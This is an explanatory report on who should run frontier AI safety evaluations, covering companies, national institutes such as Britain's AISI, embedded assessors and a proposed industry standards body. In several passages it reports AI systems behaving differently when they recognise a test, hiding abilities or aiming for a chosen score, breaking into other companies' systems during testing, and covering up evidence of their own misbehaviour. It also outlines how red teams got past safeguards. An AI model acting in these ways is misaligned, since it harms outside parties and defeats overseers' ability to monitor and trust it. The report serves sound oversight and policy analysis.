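# Who should evaluate the safety of advanced AI: companies, national institutes or international bodies?

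## What is an AI safety evaluation, and what does it mean to have authority over it?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test that companies and governments use to judge how much risk an AI model poses. Some tests measure what a model can do, others what it tends to do, and others how well its protections hold up against attempts to bypass them. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

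Such models need testing because nobody designs their abilities one by one. A developer trains a model on huge amounts of data and then has to find out what it has learned. Some abilities appear only when a tester finds the right way of asking or connects the model to the right software tools, a search that specialists call "capability elicitation". Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whoever controls the tests therefore has some influence over those decisions. Technical authority is the recognised standing to set the tests, run them, interpret the results or say what must be done in response, and several organisations can each hold a part of it.

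At first, companies tested their own models. Until late 2023, they usually just briefed government officials on the potential risks (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). In November 2023, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. That month, Britain also turned a small taskforce on such models, set up in April, into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). The United States announced its own institute the same month (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory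 powers.

### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous capabilities show whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions. Newer ones often have the model work as an agent that takes a long series of actions with software tools. These tests can be demanding to prepare. For example, to test whether a model would help a beginner in biology engineer a harmful pathogen, testers may need questions from subject experts, classified data on existing engineered pathogens, and ways past the model's protections (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, 2025).

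Those protections, or safeguards, include training that makes a model refuse certain requests and filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Evaluators usually test them by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But the results depend heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a flaw does not mean the risk is low.

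A model may also misbehave without any attacker, so evaluators test its tendencies, called propensities in the technical literature, such as whether it deceives users or cheats on a task by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. These results are perhaps the hardest to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use and may behave differently when they recognize a test.

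Deciding whether a model is safe to release takes more than one kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical company process in which internal teams first assess what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are enough to contain it. A model with worrying capabilities may still pass if its safeguards are strong enough, and companies may skip the second stage for a model with modest capabilities.

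### How much the evaluator gets to see

What an evaluator can find out depends on the access the developer gives it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into four levels.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product on sale, like any customer | Safeguards can mask the model's real abilities, and any warning comes after release |
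| Black-box | Query the model before release and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or with the filters off | Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs |
| Grey-box | See some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and retrain the model on chosen data | The signals can reveal details of the design |
| White-box | Inspect and alter all the model's internal states, and retrain it towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing | The risk of leaks and theft is highest |

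Even white-box access doesn't require the developer to hand over the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot undo the release, so every user has permanent white-box access. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that evaluators testing such a model for misuse need equally deep access, because a malicious user could retrain it.

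Evaluators also need background information (what data went into training, what the company's own tests found) and time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

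All these levels concern the model, but some risks lie in how a company runs its models internally, and to assess those an evaluator needs access to logs, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempts to give outsiders roughly the access an employee has. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, after models in internal testing there had escaped their restrictions and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Testing a public product would not have revealed this, but even on site the investigators could not query the model involved. The heads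 of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessments.

### Six tasks, and who might hold them

Access and testing are only part of the work. From the first rule to the last check, it divides into six tasks:

1. setting the standard or risk threshold, which defines how much is too much;
2. designing the test;
3. running it;
4. interpreting the result;
5. deciding whether to release the model, and what to fix first;
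6. checking that the company has carried out the decision.

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell it worldwide. (The model and its results are invented.) In its safety framework, a document explaining how a developer will handle serious risks, the company has promised that it will sell a model able to take over a well-defended corporate network unaided only with extra safeguards. The company set this threshold itself, though a legislature could do so instead. Real frameworks contain many if-then commitments of this kind. OpenAI's has a High level, at which OpenAI requires safeguards, and a Critical level, at which it would halt further development until it had stronger ones.

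A national institute designs the test. Its staff build a simulated company network containing weaknesses that the country's intelligence services have seen real attackers use. The company could not have done this because it has no right to see that information. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that only authorised government bodies may run certain tests that touch on national security. However, Thurnherr and colleagues observe that people without a security clearance can develop a large share of even the biological tests.

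The company then hires a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both the developer and the government, to run the test. Heron takes over the network in three of 20 attempts.

The company and the institute accept the same data but disagree about how to interpret it. The company's scientists point out that the simulated network had no defenders, who in real life would have noticed the intruder. The institute's staff reply that an attacker can try as often as they like, and that at a success rate of three in 20, ten independent attempts have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Heron is below the threshold if the company's interpretation prevails and above it if the institute's does. The evaluator that ran the test may have no say in which interpretation is adopted.

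The company's chief executive decides whether to release Heron. The executive accepts the institute's interpretation and releases the model with a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Office has some regulatory power over the company, because it can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act.

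Finally, someone has to check that the filter works and that the company has switched it on for every customer. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, which confirms a specific claim, and distinguish it from evaluation, which measures. An auditor, an embedded evaluator or the institute could do it. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Verification is also the easiest task to leave undone, because by then the model is on sale and the test no longer gets much attention.

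The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues, gives some evidence of what happens to findings after evaluators publish them. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, companies had not publicly reported a specific and proportionate response that they credited to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, but had taken binding action on only one. Companies may have fixed some flaws quietly, so the true rate of neglect may be a good deal lower than 86%. But outsiders cannot distinguish quiet fixes from neglect, which is itself a gap in the sixth task.

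### Expertise, independence, legal power and legitimacy

Heron's case involved a company, a third-party evaluator, a national institute and a regulator. Authority over an evaluation could also belong to a network of national bodies or to an intergovernmental body. In a network, like the one that bodies from several countries have worked in since 2024, each member keeps its own mandate and staff. States create an intergovernmental body and give it its own mandate and its own staff or experts. Examples include the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and, outside the field, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Some of these categories overlap, as with the EU's AI Office, a regulator that also evaluates models.

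Companies start with an advantage over all other parties because they hold the models, data and logs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that this lets them largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret the results.

Four qualities determine whether a body is fit for one of the six tasks, and it may well have one without the others. Companies, for example, have plenty of expertise, meaning the people and equipment to build a good test and interpret the results, but they lack independence because they stand to gain from a favourable result.

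Evaluators can be more or less independent. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places them on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (under contract to the company) to third-party (independent). By that stricter definition, the firm that tested Heron was a second party. Thurnherr and colleagues see the same problem in evaluators that depend on repeat business from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to keep those companies happy.

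Legal power is the right to demand access, or to penalise or stop a company. The British institute has a strong technical team, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. The AI Office has legal powers, but it still has to recruit engineers, and public bodies compete for them with far richer companies.

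Legitimacy, which is harder to define, means that the people affected by a judgement accept the body's right to make it. A national institute gets its legitimacy from its own state, so it may have little abroad. An intergovernmental body may have the backing of many states but no right to examine any model. Technical skill does not guarantee legitimacy either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some third-party evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, part of which prioritises the dangers of advanced AI.

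Lawmakers can divide the tasks with these differences in mind, as California did in Senate Bill 53, its law on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design and run their own risk management, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then have the power to verify the companies' claims.

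## Why leave evaluation to the companies that build the models?

California's lawmakers left companies to run their own risk management because the companies know most about their own models. The same reasoning applies to testing anywhere. A developer can do five of the six tasks in-house, from setting the threshold to deciding on release, often sooner and more cheaply than an outsider could. Only the sixth, checking that the company has carried out its own decision, clearly needs an outsider.

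### What developers have that outsiders lack

Much of a developer's advantage lies in capability elicitation, the search for a model's hidden abilities. Anyone can put a fixed list of biology questions to a model, but a manual search is harder to delegate because the testers try something, look at the result and adjust, always on one particular model. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that developing such tests can require about as much access as running them. The developer's staff have that access from the start of training, and they remember what worked on the previous model. When a score is lower than expected, they can check the training records to find out whether the model lacks the ability or the test was faulty, while an outsider who has only the score must guess.

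Developers can also test earlier, by examining a half-trained model and changing course if a dangerous ability turns up sooner than they expected. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares AI testing with chipmaking. A manufacturer that measures a silicon wafer at every step learns which step went wrong in time to act, while one that tests only at the end of the production line learns just that the wafer has failed. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs an AI company, considers frontier evaluation today to be largely an end-of-line test.

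Secrecy is a further reason to keep the work in-house. An unreleased model is a valuable trade secret, and thieves who copied its weights could strip out its safeguards. Each outside organisation with deep access gives thieves another target. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had suffered two notable security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. The key gave them only the access that a paying customer could have had, but the theft would still worry a company deciding whether to let an unreleased model off its own servers.

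Companies may also find it easier to hire specialists and pay for tests. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that governments tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build up skills in new fields, while private firms, especially start-ups, attract specialists by making investments that may not pay off for years. Testing is also expensive. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American testing organisation and wrote that its funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Otherwise, he argued, it could not attract the best technical staff or pay for the computing. Industry funding is also arguably fairer, since the companies stand to gain most from the models and taxpayers have no obvious reason to pay for checking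 them.

Nearly all of this concerns where testers should work, what they should see and who should pay, and it doesn't follow that they have to be the developer's employees. Taylor draws the opposite conclusion from the chipmaking comparison, arguing that the government team of 2023 should have worked inside the AI companies but had neither the funding nor the access to do so. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that companies might bear most of the cost, but see risks in letting them do the evaluating as well. Companies do have long familiarity with their models, which outsiders cannot easily acquire. This favours the companies, particularly when time is short. If a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever can finish it fastest.

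### How a framework turns a test result into a safeguard

Safety frameworks are meant to set a company's response to an evaluation result before anyone knows the result. Few people would trust a company that decided how concerned to be only after seeing each one.

OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it defines what a model must be able to do to count as High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help.

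Suppose OpenAI had built Heron, the invented model that took over a simulated corporate network in three of 20 attempts. The process would run roughly like this:

1. Staff run automated tests. If these suggest that Heron may be near a threshold, specialists investigate more slowly and thoroughly.
2. They set out the evidence in a Capabilities Report, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether Heron has reached High.
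3. If it has, staff must write a Safeguards Report before release. It describes the protections, such as filters, monitoring of accounts and tighter security around the weights, and the evidence that they work.
4. The committee judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership takes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, because such a model could do harm before anyone sells it.

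This is much better than improvisation. Readers can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, and an employee who objects to a release can cite a written commitment. But the thresholds are defined in words, so people can argue about whether a simulated network with no defenders is a "reasonably" well-defended target. The company also wrote the rules and can change them. One clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the overall risk has changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. This is partly reasonable, since holding back alone would not remove the danger, but it means that the least careful developer can influence the others' standards.

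### The conflict of interest

A company that has spent heavily on training a model earns nothing from selling it until release, and its safety testers work for the people who want to sell it. Under that pressure, even an honest tester can stop looking for a dangerous ability a little early, or choose the milder of two plausible readings, and believe both decisions were right. In Heron's case, the company's scientists had a respectable argument for the milder reading. If the company had judged alone, it might never have heard the institute's reply about repeated attempts. Deliberate manipulation is also possible. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which a model, trained or prompted to do so, hid particular abilities or aimed for a chosen score.

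How much the conflict matters depends, in their view, on how grave the risk is and whether outsiders can check the result. They draw on a study by Stein and colleagues of nine auditing regimes in other industries. Public bodies, or private ones appointed by a public body, tended to do more of the evaluating and judging where the risk was high and the information sensitive, although too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient. By that reasoning, a company can safely measure for itself how often its model gives wrong answers about tax law, because customers will find out if it understates the error rate. But it is a poor sole judge of whether the model helps people make pathogens, because a mistake might be discovered only after people are harmed.

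Competition makes the conflict worse. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development, and according to The Straits Times, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. Their motives may be mixed, but they would hardly need to ask everyone to slow down if each felt free to take extra time alone.

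There is some direct evidence of how well a company judges the safety of its own models. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material from Anthropic, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even the updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but Anthropic's staff had settled on a claim that informed outsiders with less access found unproven. Anthropic deserves credit for making the disagreement possible, and it had also given METR an unredacted copy of a separate report on whether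 Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work.

Hiring an outside evaluator reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. According to Brundage and colleagues, deep outside assessments are done under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers of the finished report usually cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. An evaluator that charges a fee depends on the company for income, and even a non-profit that takes no fee depends on it for future access. Evaluators also need the company to be honest with them. After an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR's reviewers acknowledged that they had taken many of the company's answers on trust and that their methods would not have held up against a developer determined to game them.

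Brundage and colleagues describe the record of companies "grading their own homework" in other industries as checkered, and the US aviation regulator's delegation of safety checks to Boeing is probably the best-known warning. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI companies and would get more work if governments took the advice, which is a reason to examine their proposed remedy closely. The problem they describe, however, is visible in the companies' own conduct.

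### The testing incidents of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI systems from three developers had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

In the most serious known case, an OpenAI system taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hall stresses in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that the agents did this without human instruction. Reuters reported on 28 July, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's agent had also compromised an account at a second technology company. Two days later, Anthropic said that its Claude models had accessed three companies' systems during tests. The Information reported on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company. That makes six outside companies, unless some of the victims overlap.

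The timing at Hugging Face matters most for the argument about deference. According to Taylor, Hugging Face had spotted the intruder and shut it out five days before OpenAI realised that one of its own tests was responsible. The main reason to defer to a developer is that it claims to know its model better than anyone and to be able to watch it at every step. OpenAI held the logs and had designed or chosen the test, but Hugging Face still noticed the problem first. Having the information was not enough, because someone also had to examine it with the right question in mind.

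The episode also shows that a bad test can harm people outside the company that runs it. Hugging Face had no part in deciding how OpenAI would contain its models, yet its staff had to deal with the break-in. A company has less reason to spend money on preventing mistakes when the damage falls on other people, and those people have a fair claim to some say in how the company tests.

However, an outside evaluator could have had the same accident. A capable hacking model is dangerous to test anywhere, and a national institute or small non-profit may well have weaker containment than OpenAI. The companies also responded to the incidents. OpenAI slowed the training of its models to improve security, as Reuters reported in August, and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. Anthropic announced its own incidents. But the public learned of the Meta case from the press, and outsiders can't know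 how many similar events have gone unreported. The incidents are therefore a strong reason to have outsiders oversee companies' testing, but a weaker reason to stop companies from testing.

Monitoring AI systems may get harder. METR warned in October 2026 that these systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems. If a model has tampered with its logs, an investigator who arrives afterwards will learn little from them, even with full access.

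### Letting outsiders in

If the case for companies rests on access, the natural reply is to give outsiders the same access on the company's premises, so that its secrets stay there. Both leading American developers have moved in this direction, but on different terms. Anthropic published its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

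| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who decides to publish | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor, independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request a delay |

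The difference in scope is probably the most important. An assessor who can see what an employee sees can follow a suspicion from a model to the team that trained it, while one with an agreed scope may have to ask for more access. The power to redact is hard to judge in advance, because an embarrassing finding and a confidential detail can appear in the same sentence, and the companies have not had to settle many such disputes in public. OpenAI can only request a delay, not impose one, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse.

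Anthropic likens the METR staff to resident bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks. But an examiner works for a public authority, and the bank must open its books. Anthropic invited the METR staff, and no law obliges the company to keep them there. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. METR also appears on both companies' lists, so a mistake in its methods could go unnoticed at two of the most advanced developers at once.

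Brundage and colleagues offer a way to say how much such an arrangement is worth. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely largely on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they lean less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole organisation. It is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
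- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** would have auditors take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but according to the paper, no audit available in January 2026 could rule out significant deception by the company being audited. Every level below AAL-4 relies to some extent on the company's good faith, which sceptics of company testing doubt.

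The paper's other recommendations address the auditors' dependence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between a developer and an audit firm, and work under standard terms so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. They would choose their own measures of safety where necessary, while the company could correct errors of fact. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped holding, since a change to a model can make a report misleading within days. Embedded assessors can notice such a change because they are already in the building, but that may not be enough. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

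Governments have so far mostly encouraged these arrangements without defining them. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left some questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

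One of those questions is what "independent" means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, points out that the signatories promised outside assessments without settling who is qualified to do them or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Another could agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risk, and customers might still take its favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real, and two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

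### A self-regulator without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, which could fill this gap. It would operate without government oversight and start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tentatively named Authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Whether it would also test models itself was still under discussion in September, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). CAISI, the American national institute, currently does that kind of testing for the government.

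The model for this approach is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. It gets most of its funding from industry fees. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel those that break them, so brokers appear to police themselves.

But FINRA works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives it much of its strength. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that it expels loses most of its business. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes, usually after inviting public comment, so FINRA can't freely write lenient rules for its members. A firm that thinks its punishment is unfair can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers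 or withdraw its registration.

Without the SEC, each of these things changes. A developer could decline to join the Standards Authority, or leave after an unfavourable finding, and keep selling its models. If the members agreed on a weak threshold, nobody outside the Authority could reject it. A small developer that failed a test written by its largest competitors would have no public body to appeal to. The Authority's penalties would harm only a member's reputation, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on its certificate. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers remain undefined.

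The three companies seem to have understood this. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, but gave up on it, at least for now, when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. So the lack of a regulator is due as much to political failure as to a wish to escape supervision. A private body could still be useful, because common definitions would stop each company from choosing its own thresholds, and a list of qualified auditors would address much of Desai's complaint.

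Competitors are more critical. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American firms of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the September accord, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men have commercial reasons for their views. Their objections also illustrate the membership problem, because a standard that Meta ignored would not cover one of the three developers behind the summer's incidents.

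Rivals who agree on when to release their products also risk breaking competition law. The SEC's supervision gives FINRA some protection that a purely private body would lack. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a special waiver suggests. Agreeing on a test is also easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product. Taylor has a more fundamental objection to Hassabis's original proposal, under which AI companies would fund the body and volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor thinks this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

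As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Authority had opened. Meanwhile, companies kept making voluntary promises. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to ten principles for responsible development, which a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

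Several bills in the US Congress would create a public regulator for frontier AI, and some reformers want to build the whole evaluation system around one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that outside organisations carry out examinations under the government's direction, without ever replacing it as the central authority. Developers would also have to tell the government in confidence how far they had automated their own research. Under this plan, companies would no longer have the final say on how to interpret what they know about their models.

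## What can a national institute do that a company cannot?

Moving the final say from companies to a government would achieve little unless the government could contribute something of its own. Supporters of national institutes say these bodies can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, have no product to sell, can compare rival developers' models, and can speak directly to ministers.

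Access to classified information is the hardest of these advantages for a company to copy. To judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would help an attacker, a tester may need classified records of which methods past weapons programmes tried and why they failed. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that institutes can play an important part in safety evaluation because they have access to national security information. But secrecy makes this advantage hard to verify, since outsiders can't examine a classified test or compare it with a company's.

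A national institute can test models more independently than a company can, because its income does not depend on whether a model passes. This removes the main conflict of interest in company testing, although a government may have other interests, such as seeing its own AI industry grow.

An institute can also run the same test on many developers' models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company could attempt a similar comparison, but its rivals would be very unlikely to give it access to versions of their models with the safeguards off, and readers would have reason to doubt the results.

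AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, its interim director is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. A company can contact ministers too, but they have to consider what it stands to gain.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

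AISI is the best established national institute and has published enough work to test these claims. It reports an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100, which doesn't quite match AISI's figure. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. By comparison, Araujo and colleagues found that the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024.

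AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. The Star reported that by May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The companies' responses to such findings have varied a good deal from case to case.

### GPT-5: findings that led to repairs

In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was preparing against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. OpenAI turned off individual safeguards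 so that the testers could probe the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities in detail, including settings that let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI then changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content.

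According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

This is the clearest published case of AISI changing a developer's product. CEPA writes that the vulnerabilities would have allowed users to develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. In its own account, OpenAI attributes fixes to only some of the reports and doesn't date each fix. Getting past a safeguard is also only one step towards a weapon. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 documentation that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

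It is also unclear how much of this work required a government. AISI's team combined knowledge of biosecurity with skill at attacking AI systems, and a good private team might have both. OpenAI used several other outside testers and reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. AISI certainly added a skilled team that OpenAI trusted with its prototypes and that did not stand to gain or lose a sale from the result.

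Anthropic has also changed its safeguards after government testing. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that British and American government testers attacked successive versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got through with disguised text and automated attacks, among other methods, and Anthropic altered the classifiers' architecture and improved its filters. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models, although every system remained vulnerable to some attack. Companies had their own reasons to improve, so nobody can say how much of that gain is due to AISI.

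### Claude Mythos Preview: a second opinion

Tests of dangerous capabilities give a developer less to fix than tests of safeguards. Capability tests mainly inform decisions about release, but Anthropic had already made its decision when AISI published its results in April 2026.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but judged it too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety, and its evaluation appeared within a week.

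AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Those tasks test skills in isolation, so AISI also used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

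The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part. CEPA's summary that AISI warned Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure goes well beyond AISI's published evaluation. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

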